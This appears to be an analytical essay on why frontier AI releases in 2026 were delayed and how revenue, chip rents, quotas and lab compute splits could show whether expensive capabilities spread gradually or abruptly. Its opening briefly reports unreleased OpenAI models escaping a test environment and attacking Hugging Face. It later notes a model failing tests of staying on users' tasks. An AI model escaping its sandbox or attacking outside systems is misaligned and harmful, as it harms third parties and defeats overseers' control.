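OpenAI had already launched Astra several weeks late. Over the summer, other unreleased OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI rebuilt some of its safety tools before releasing Astra. It also judged Astra to be its first model to cross its threshold for critical cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find and exploit weaknesses in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI reserved Astra's strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted defenders.

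Safety therefore explains the delay before September, and probably OpenAI's choice of first users. The reason subscribers had to wait after 3 September is less clear. Notebookcheck quotes an OpenAI notice that buying credits would not give anybody earlier access, so price was not the immediate obstacle. OpenAI could have been checking its safeguards on a small number of users or waiting for chips, and outsiders could not have told which.

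The limits on use that followed look more like a response to running cost. Plus subscribers got a limited amount of Astra, and only in Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for longer tasks and programming. Pro subscribers could also use it in ordinary chat, with up to 50 messages a week on the $100-a-month plan or 200 on the $200 plan. Concern about dangerous answers alone would not explain why higher-paying subscribers got four times as many messages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes similar differences between plans for GPT-6 Pro, a more powerful option that the company offered on the Pro and business plans but not on Plus.

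Astra's price may be a poor guide to its cost. Willison pointed out on launch day that OpenAI charged exactly what Anthropic charged for Fable 5 and 5.1. In November, Anthropic cut the price of its best public model to $8 and $40, and eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price. Two companies with different models and chips are unlikely to have identical costs, so each was probably watching what the other charged.

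Using the model still became cheaper. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its predecessor on a test of professional tasks while writing 22% fewer tokens. With the 20% price cut, the output for those tasks would cost about 38% less than it had eleven weeks earlier. If the cost kept falling at that rate, it would fall tenfold in a year, though this estimate rests on one test that OpenAI chose.

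### Why a slow release proves little in 2026

Before 2026, one could reasonably suspect that a laboratory released a model slowly because of cost or scarce chips. That inference is now much weaker, because governments and safety teams also delay releases.

On 12 June, three days into one release, the American government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over fears that users could get around the safeguards. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not reliably block only foreigners at such short notice, so it cut off everyone, as Free Press Journal explains. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after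 a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

For GPT-5.6, the government requested a different kind of restriction. AI Central's *Held At The Door* explains that an executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to test frontier models before wide release and required developers to give the government up to thirty days of access. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June and limited it to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. AI Central reports that the group was about twenty organisations, each approved by the government, and The Stack gives the same figure, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI began a public release on 9 July, after the administration had approved it, Quartz (2026) reports.

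OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to the arrangement, saying that it should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. The announcement also contains good evidence that cost had nothing to do with the 13-day wait. OpenAI held back three models together. The cheapest, Luna, was part of a family designed for the mass market and cost $1 and $6, a fifth of Sol's price, but it waited just as long as Sol.

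The company also planned to offer Sol at very high speed on specialized Cerebras chips, and said only selected customers would get this version at first, "as we expand capacity". The government therefore limited the model family's general release, while a chip shortage limited its fastest version. Someone who knew only that few customers had the fast version in July could easily have mistaken the chip shortage for a government restriction.

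In the autumn, Google released two other models in stages and OpenAI cancelled a launch. Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site, reports that Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers and promised it to paying customers after more safety tests. Those customers got it 13 days after the announcement. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra ready to launch at a conference but cancelled the day before because the model had failed tests of whether it kept to the tasks its users set. Google previewed Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders in late October and put it on general sale on 10 November.

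An example with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose expense slows the release of half of all costly models. If only 10% of the other half are released slowly, then a slow release raises the probability that expense was a cause from 50% to 91%. If safety policy and government orders slow the release of 80% of the other half, a slow release raises that probability only to 56%.

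A safety restriction can also hide a shortage of chips, because the laboratory serves fewer people while the restriction lasts and can use the time to install more chips. A company short of chips therefore loses little by waiting for a government test, and may find it easier to tell customers about the test than about the shortage.

Google launched both Argon and Carbon at $2 and $10, and TecAdmin reported in November that both prices would double on 1 December. A low launch price may be a temporary offer, and a high one may include a large profit, so we can't infer what a model costs to run from its launch price without the developer's accounts.

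### Keeping the best model off the market

A laboratory might also withhold a model because it can make more money without selling it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the best strategy depends on a company's lead. A company that is far ahead can sell its model at a large profit. When several companies have equally good models, the models become cheap, and companies make their money from products built with them. A company with a narrow lead might do best by keeping its newest model private and using it to build products that its rivals can't match.

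For example, suppose a laboratory has a model that can write accounting software much better than any other. If it sells the model, existing accounting software companies can use it to improve their own products. If it keeps the model to itself for a year, it can launch a rival product while those companies are still working with weaker tools. To outsiders, the withheld model would look much like one that was too expensive to sell.

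Altman rejected the idea, saying that he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands" and that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". His denial is not strong evidence by itself, because a company planning to withhold its models would also have reason to reassure the customers who depend on them. OpenAI's conduct is more informative, since it released Astra to ordinary subscribers despite the delay and began selling an improved version for less ten weeks later.

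Big Technology itself considers the scenario unlikely, partly because laboratories that withheld models would lose their API revenue as they prepared to sell shares. In July, competition also led Anthropic to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive plans. A company that keeps a model to itself risks losing customers to a rival whose model is nearly as good.

Laboratories do restrict their models to protect themselves from competitors. Fable 5's classifiers look for distillation attempts as well as dangerous requests, and pass both to an older model. Anthropic justifies this on safety grounds, since a distilled copy might lack safeguards, but the restriction also makes it harder for rivals to catch up. Xataka makes a similar point about OpenAI, which had just broken up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and blamed it partly on people linked to Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. A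 developer can truthfully cite safety as the reason for a restriction without mentioning that it also protects profits.

Commercial withholding seems most plausible for models that a laboratory has shown but not offered to anyone, such as OpenAI's mathematics model. It is a poor explanation for releases that reached the public in two weeks, because a company would have hardly any time to build a product.

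### How long customers waited

The delays differ greatly in length and in probable cause.

| Delay | Length | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview to the released o3 | About 4 months | Cost plausible, but the models differed |
| GPT-4.5, from Pro to Plus subscribers | About 1 week, as planned | Chips |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | About 2 months | Safety, perhaps with cost |
| Mythos-level hacking ability, for customers without vetting | About 8 months so far | Safety |
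| Suspension of Fable 5 | 19 days | Government |
| Fable 5's exclusion from the Pro plan's allowance | 136 days by 3 December 2026 | Running cost and chips |
| GPT-5.6, from preview to public release | 13 days | Government |
| GPT-6 Astra, from first organisations to subscribers | At least several days | Safety or chips |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from announcement to general sale | 13 days | Safety |

Cost and chip shortages clearly caused only two of these delays. In both, the companies sold the model to some customers immediately and made those on cheaper plans wait or pay by use. Since 2025, expense has therefore limited how much people could use a model for a fixed fee more than whether they could buy it. Total use may still have been much lower than it would have been with more chips, but release dates don't measure use.

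The longest continuing delay is for hacking ability, and price is not the cause. Anthropic still requires vetting for access, even though the price of Mythos-class models has fallen by two-thirds. A forecast based only on cost would have wrongly predicted wider access.

None of these models was expensive enough to test what would happen with the $10,000-an-hour system. At 35 tokens a second, a model generates 126,000 tokens an hour. That output would have cost about $19 from GPT-4.5, $16 from Mythos Preview and $6 from Astra. Input costs extra. In the Artificial Analysis test of Astra at max effort, the whole task cost about 2.4 times as much as the output alone. If the same ratio held for all three models, an hour's work would cost less than $50. Although that is expensive for software, it is cheap compared with a lawyer, so we should not expect the price of these models to have held back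 professional use for years.

The o3 preview was much closer to the hypothetical system. OpenAI replaced it with a cheaper version before anyone could buy it, which fits the abrupt picture. But the cheaper version was also less capable, and under the abrupt picture it should have kept most of what made the expensive one valuable.

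## Observations that would tell the two pictures apart

The next very expensive demonstration could be a better test than the releases of the past two years if people decide beforehand what to look for and how much each result should count.

### How far one observation should move belief

Suppose somebody thinks the gradual and abrupt pictures are equally likely. A laboratory then demonstrates the $10,000-an-hour legal system, and law firms wait more than a year for a version they can afford. If such a wait has a probability of 0.6 under the gradual picture and 0.2 under the abrupt one, the odds in favor of the gradual picture move from 1:1 to 3:1, and its probability rises from 50% to 75%.

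If there is also a 70% chance that a safety test or a government order would have made the firms wait anyway under either picture, the probability of the wait becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 under the gradual picture and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 under the abrupt one. The ratio between them drops from 3 to about 1.16, and observing the wait raises the probability of the gradual picture to only 54%.

A quick release keeps its value as evidence even with the gate. The probability that the firms would get an affordable version within a year is 0.4 under the gradual picture and 0.8 under the abrupt one without the gate, or 0.12 and 0.24 with it. In both cases the result is twice as likely under the abrupt picture, so seeing it would lower the probability of the gradual picture to 33%. While safety teams and governments keep delaying releases, we can therefore learn more from an expensive capability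 that spreads quickly than from one that spreads slowly.

Related observations are easy to count twice. Quotas, waiting lists and rising chip rental prices might each be three times as likely under one picture as under the other. If they were independent, together they would move even odds to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. But a single chip shortage can cause all three, and in that case they are no stronger evidence together than one of them alone.

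Both pictures predict that the price of a fixed capability will keep falling and that a model which is cheap from the start will go on sale quickly, so neither observation would tell them apart. To use falling prices as evidence, we would need to know whether most of the fall happens before or after customers can buy the capability.

The tests below apply to a capability that, when first demonstrated, costs more to run than paying a person to do the same work. The thresholds are judgements, set where a result seems at least three times as likely under one picture as under the other.

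| Test | Strong evidence for gradual deployment | Strong evidence for abrupt deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost at first demonstration | At least 100 times human pay | At most three times human pay |
| Time until anyone can buy the capability for less than human pay, with no safety or government gate | More than two years | Less than six months |
| Use at settings that cost more than human pay | Over half of the capability's use after a year | Under a tenth after six months, with total use up tenfold |
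| Quotas, waiting lists and chip rents | Quotas last over a year and rents stay high | Quotas end within three months although use has multiplied |
| Revenue and token volume | Within 20% of the earlier trend after a year | At least double the earlier trend within a year |
| Laboratory's own share of the expensive system's running time | Under a fifth | Over half, with a cheap successor within six months |

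### Running cost and the wait for an affordable version

The thresholds for running cost are based on the usual fall in price of five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs 100 times human pay would take two to three years to match it, and one that costs three times human pay would take six to eight months. Measured costs have ranged from about 3% of human pay on METR's software tasks to a thousand times human pay for o3 on puzzles.

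Outsiders usually have to work from prices, which can be far above what a laboratory spends. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates, from accounts published in October 2026, that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and took in $16.3 billion. On average, then, running its models cost about a seventh of what customers paid. At that ratio, a system sold at $350 an hour would cost Anthropic $50 an hour to run, so the company could use it for work that no customer would pay $350 an hour for. But the average covers all of Anthropic's models, and a new, very expensive one could have a much thinner margin. As with the Erdős conjectures, a system can also look cheaper than it is if the published cost leaves out failed attempts.

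The second test measures the time from the first demonstration of a capability until any customer can buy it for less than they would pay a person to do the same work. The release date is the wrong endpoint, because the laboratory might put the $10,000 system on sale the day after the demonstration and find few buyers. The quickest recent releases, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale the day their makers announced them, but both were cheap enough that a same-day release would be expected under either picture.

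Two errors would make the wait before release look too short. A laboratory may have passed the threshold long before it told anyone, so counting from the announcement would miss part of the wait. Or it may sell a weaker model under the same name, as OpenAI did with o3. Outsiders can correct the second error by giving the product the same test as the demonstration, but they need the laboratory's records to correct the first.

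### Who uses the most expensive settings

If deployment is gradual, people will have to pay for high-effort settings and premium plans to get the new capability for a year or more. Use at those settings will grow slowly, then move to cheaper ones as the price falls. If deployment is abrupt, a cheaper model will soon do the same work for many more people.

The laboratory can see which setting each customer chose, and intermediaries such as OpenRouter can see this for their own traffic, but nobody else can. The nearest public figures describe large customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that around 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the twelve months to September 2026. Together they accounted for at least $2.5 billion, or 7%, of the company's revenue of about $35 billion, and probably a good deal more. But a customer can spend $10 million by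 sending a cheap model enough simple questions, so we can't infer from these figures how much people use the expensive settings.

Even the right figures could be misleading, because if a laboratory made high effort the default, use of that setting would jump without anyone having decided it was worth the money. Counting only the tasks that a model fails at lower settings would be better.

### Quotas and chip rents

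When many people suddenly want a capability that uses a lot of computing power, they should run into quotas and waiting lists, and the hourly price of renting AI chips should rise. This could happen in the first few weeks under either picture. In the abrupt picture, a cheaper version of the model and chips taken from other uses relieve the shortage within months, whereas in the gradual picture every copy still needs so many chips that the laboratory has to ration access for a year or more.

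There was rationing for much of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand, although the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. By early December, Anthropic had kept its Fable models out of the normal allowance on its $20 plan for four and a half months, which is between the two thresholds.

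Chip rents also rose, but by how much depends on who was measuring.

| Source of the prices | Chip | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn | H200 | January to October 2026 | Up 160% |
| Ornn | B200 | January to October 2026 | Up 120% |
| Ornn | H100 | January to October 2026 | Up 35% |
| Silicon Data | B200 | January to August 2026 | Just under $5 an hour to $5.50–5.80 |
| Silicon Data | H100 | January to August 2026 | Just under $2 an hour to nearly $3 |
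| Nebius list price | B200 | From 1 October 2026 | $7.15 an hour to $8.50 |
| Nebius list price | H100 | From 1 October 2026 | $3.85 an hour to $4.50 |

The Ornn figures come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives the rise as 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100. The 143% may be a mix-up of two measures, since Asianet Newsable gives that number as the largest gap between actual rents and what normal depreciation would predict. The Silicon Data figures are from *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), and those for Nebius, which rents out chips, are from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

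The timing of price changes matters more for this test than the yearly total. According to the Russian account, most rents fell in the first quarter and began to recover in April and May. H100 and B200 rents dropped to about 23% below their January level. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that B200 rents rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, and noted that the rise coincided with the release of new frontier models. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed a 40% rise in H100 rents to demand for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and open-weight models, and also mentioned demand for chips from AI companies that had just raised money.

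These explanations are plausible but hard to check. Laboratories released or previewed an important model nearly every month from April to November 2026, so almost any rise in rents came soon after one. Nebius's increase took effect four weeks after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which may be a coincidence. A fairer test would fix a window in advance, say four weeks before and after each release, and compare changes in rents within those windows with changes in other weeks.

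Even then, the result could depend on the choice of index. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an anonymous guide to rental indices, compares two series for the H100 in May 2026. One rose to about $3.20 and then fell sharply to $2.63, while the other climbed steadily to $2.64. Someone looking for a jump after a release would have found it only in the first. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, finds that the median posted price for the newest generation rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but the listings and the mix of chips also change from month to month.

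S&P Global Energy has started publishing daily US rental prices for four Nvidia chips, in dollars per hour and per million output tokens. This series should soon provide better data, and anyone with access to it can run the four-week comparison on the next release.

### A step or a slope in revenue

If customers adopt an expensive capability within months, the seller's revenue should jump above its earlier trend. If high running costs slow adoption, revenue should stay close to the trend, because the chips running the new system are unavailable to run the old one.

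Anthropic's revenue in 2026 shows how easy this test is to misread. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third. Growth therefore slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, even though it was the first in which customers could use Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model, almost throughout.

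Price cuts explain little of this. Anthropic estimates that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, and adding that back would raise third-quarter growth only to 52%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blames competition from OpenAI, users' dislike of several Claude models and perhaps the season. Anthropic also says that demand has consistently exceeded its computing power. If so, revenue would track the supply of chips, even if demand rose suddenly.

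Its purchases of computing power support that explanation. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term commitments, about half of its total compute bill. This capacity cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts and helped turn an operating profit into a loss. The abrupt picture depends on laboratories being able to buy computing power this way.

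Customers who switch laboratories also distort the figures, so it helps to add the two largest sellers together. In June, The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later, about $55 billion at the end of March 2026 and $105 billion by August.

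If revenue had kept growing at its 2025 rate of 4.7-fold a year, $30 billion would have become about $44 billion by the end of March and $74 billion by the end of July. The actual figures were about 25% and 40% higher, which is above the gradual picture's threshold but below the abrupt picture's. According to You and Bye, the dates and amounts are uncertain. The companies also count sales made through cloud companies differently. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

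You and Bye think the acceleration may have begun when coding agents passed a critical level around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They see a precedent in ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022 and reached a rate of $1 billion a year during 2023, after which growth slowed to threefold in 2024. In both cases, use rose suddenly after a product became good enough. Both products were cheap compared with human pay, so neither case shows what happens when the product costs more than a person.

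For a more formal test, one can fit two curves to the revenue data and ask which is better. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) did this for OpenAI, comparing a single exponential with one whose growth rate changes once. It used the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of data points and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. The lower score wins, so the curve with a break has to fit well enough to justify its extra parameters. This version of the test can detect a bend in the trend but not a jump in the level, and the jump is what the abrupt picture predicts. A third curve that allows a jump on the date of a release would fix that.

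Revenue can also stay flat while use rises. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so customers would have to run about 67% more tasks for revenue to stay the same. Revenue can also overstate ordinary use, because rival developers may buy large numbers of answers to train their own models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* points out that Anthropic has not said how much of its revenue comes from such purchases.

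### Token volume and business customers

Token counts avoid the problem of changing prices, but they grow very quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers process about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. At tenfold growth a year, the total rises by 78% a quarter, so even a doubling in the quarter after a release would be only slightly above the trend. OpenRouter's traffic has climbed sharply since the spring of 2026, with another jump in October, but Andreessen Horowitz cautions that it covers only part of the market. Agents also inflate token counts by rereading the same stored text many times.

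The number of business customers is a slower measure, but it is closer to what people mean by deployment. Financial Express reports that in September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Existing customers' spending had risen about ninefold, which suggests much of the growth came from firms that already had access and gave the models more work. Among customers above $100,000, the share using both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its own applications rose from around 30% to more than 50% in nine months.

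Existing customers can expand their use quickly, as the abrupt picture assumes. But the count of customers above $100,000 is based on a full year of spending, so a firm that adopted a new model in August might not appear in it until winter. Many of the customers counted may also have passed that level through ordinary growth rather than because of a new capability. Testing the two pictures would require asking firms every month which jobs they had given to AI and whether a particular model had prompted the change.

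### Inside the laboratory

In the abrupt picture, the laboratory is the main user of an expensive system and soon turns it into a cheaper one, while in the gradual picture, outside customers with very valuable problems use most of the system's running time.

Anthropic's accounts come close to showing how it divides compute between customers and its own use. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%, up from about half. This shift is in the direction Dean forecast when he said outside customers' share would shrink while their total use grew.

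Anthropic put about 66% of its compute spending into work other than serving customers, even though it had customers waiting and each dollar spent on serving them brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue. It presumably expects the other work to be worth more in the long run. However, the accounts combine spending on training runs with spending on the models its staff use every day. A company following the gradual path would also spend heavily on training, so even a share this high is only weak evidence for the abrupt picture.

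Anthropic has given another sign that research use is becoming important. Rijo reports that the company warned in its November filing that it may "imminently" meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Companies list many possible events in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that the acceleration has begun. Much better evidence would be shorter gaps between successive models, with each model cheaper to run than the last.

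### What the laboratories would have to publish

Outsiders can time public releases, record quotas and follow chip rental prices. They can also follow Anthropic's revenue, because the company became the first frontier laboratory on the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI is reportedly considering a listing in 2027. Quarterly results are too coarse for the revenue test because several changes can fall in the same quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 and OpenAI put both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on sale. Monthly figures for each model's revenue and completed tasks would let outsiders separate the effects of these changes.

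The test of running cost requires data on the total spending behind a demonstration, including failed attempts. Outsiders can time the wait for an affordable version only if they know when a model first passed the threshold inside the laboratory and whether safety concerns, a government order or a lack of chips delayed its release. The test of expensive settings requires data on each model's use by effort level and subscription plan.

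To measure internal use, a laboratory would have to report how it splits its computing power between customers, training runs, experiments and the models its own staff run. Outsiders can't work this out from public information. Epoch AI notes that developers rarely disclose even which chips they have, so it often estimates their total computing power from electricity capacity and spending, with wide margins of error. A laboratory that considers the split a trade secret could still show it to the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit, and let them publish whether internal use had passed half.
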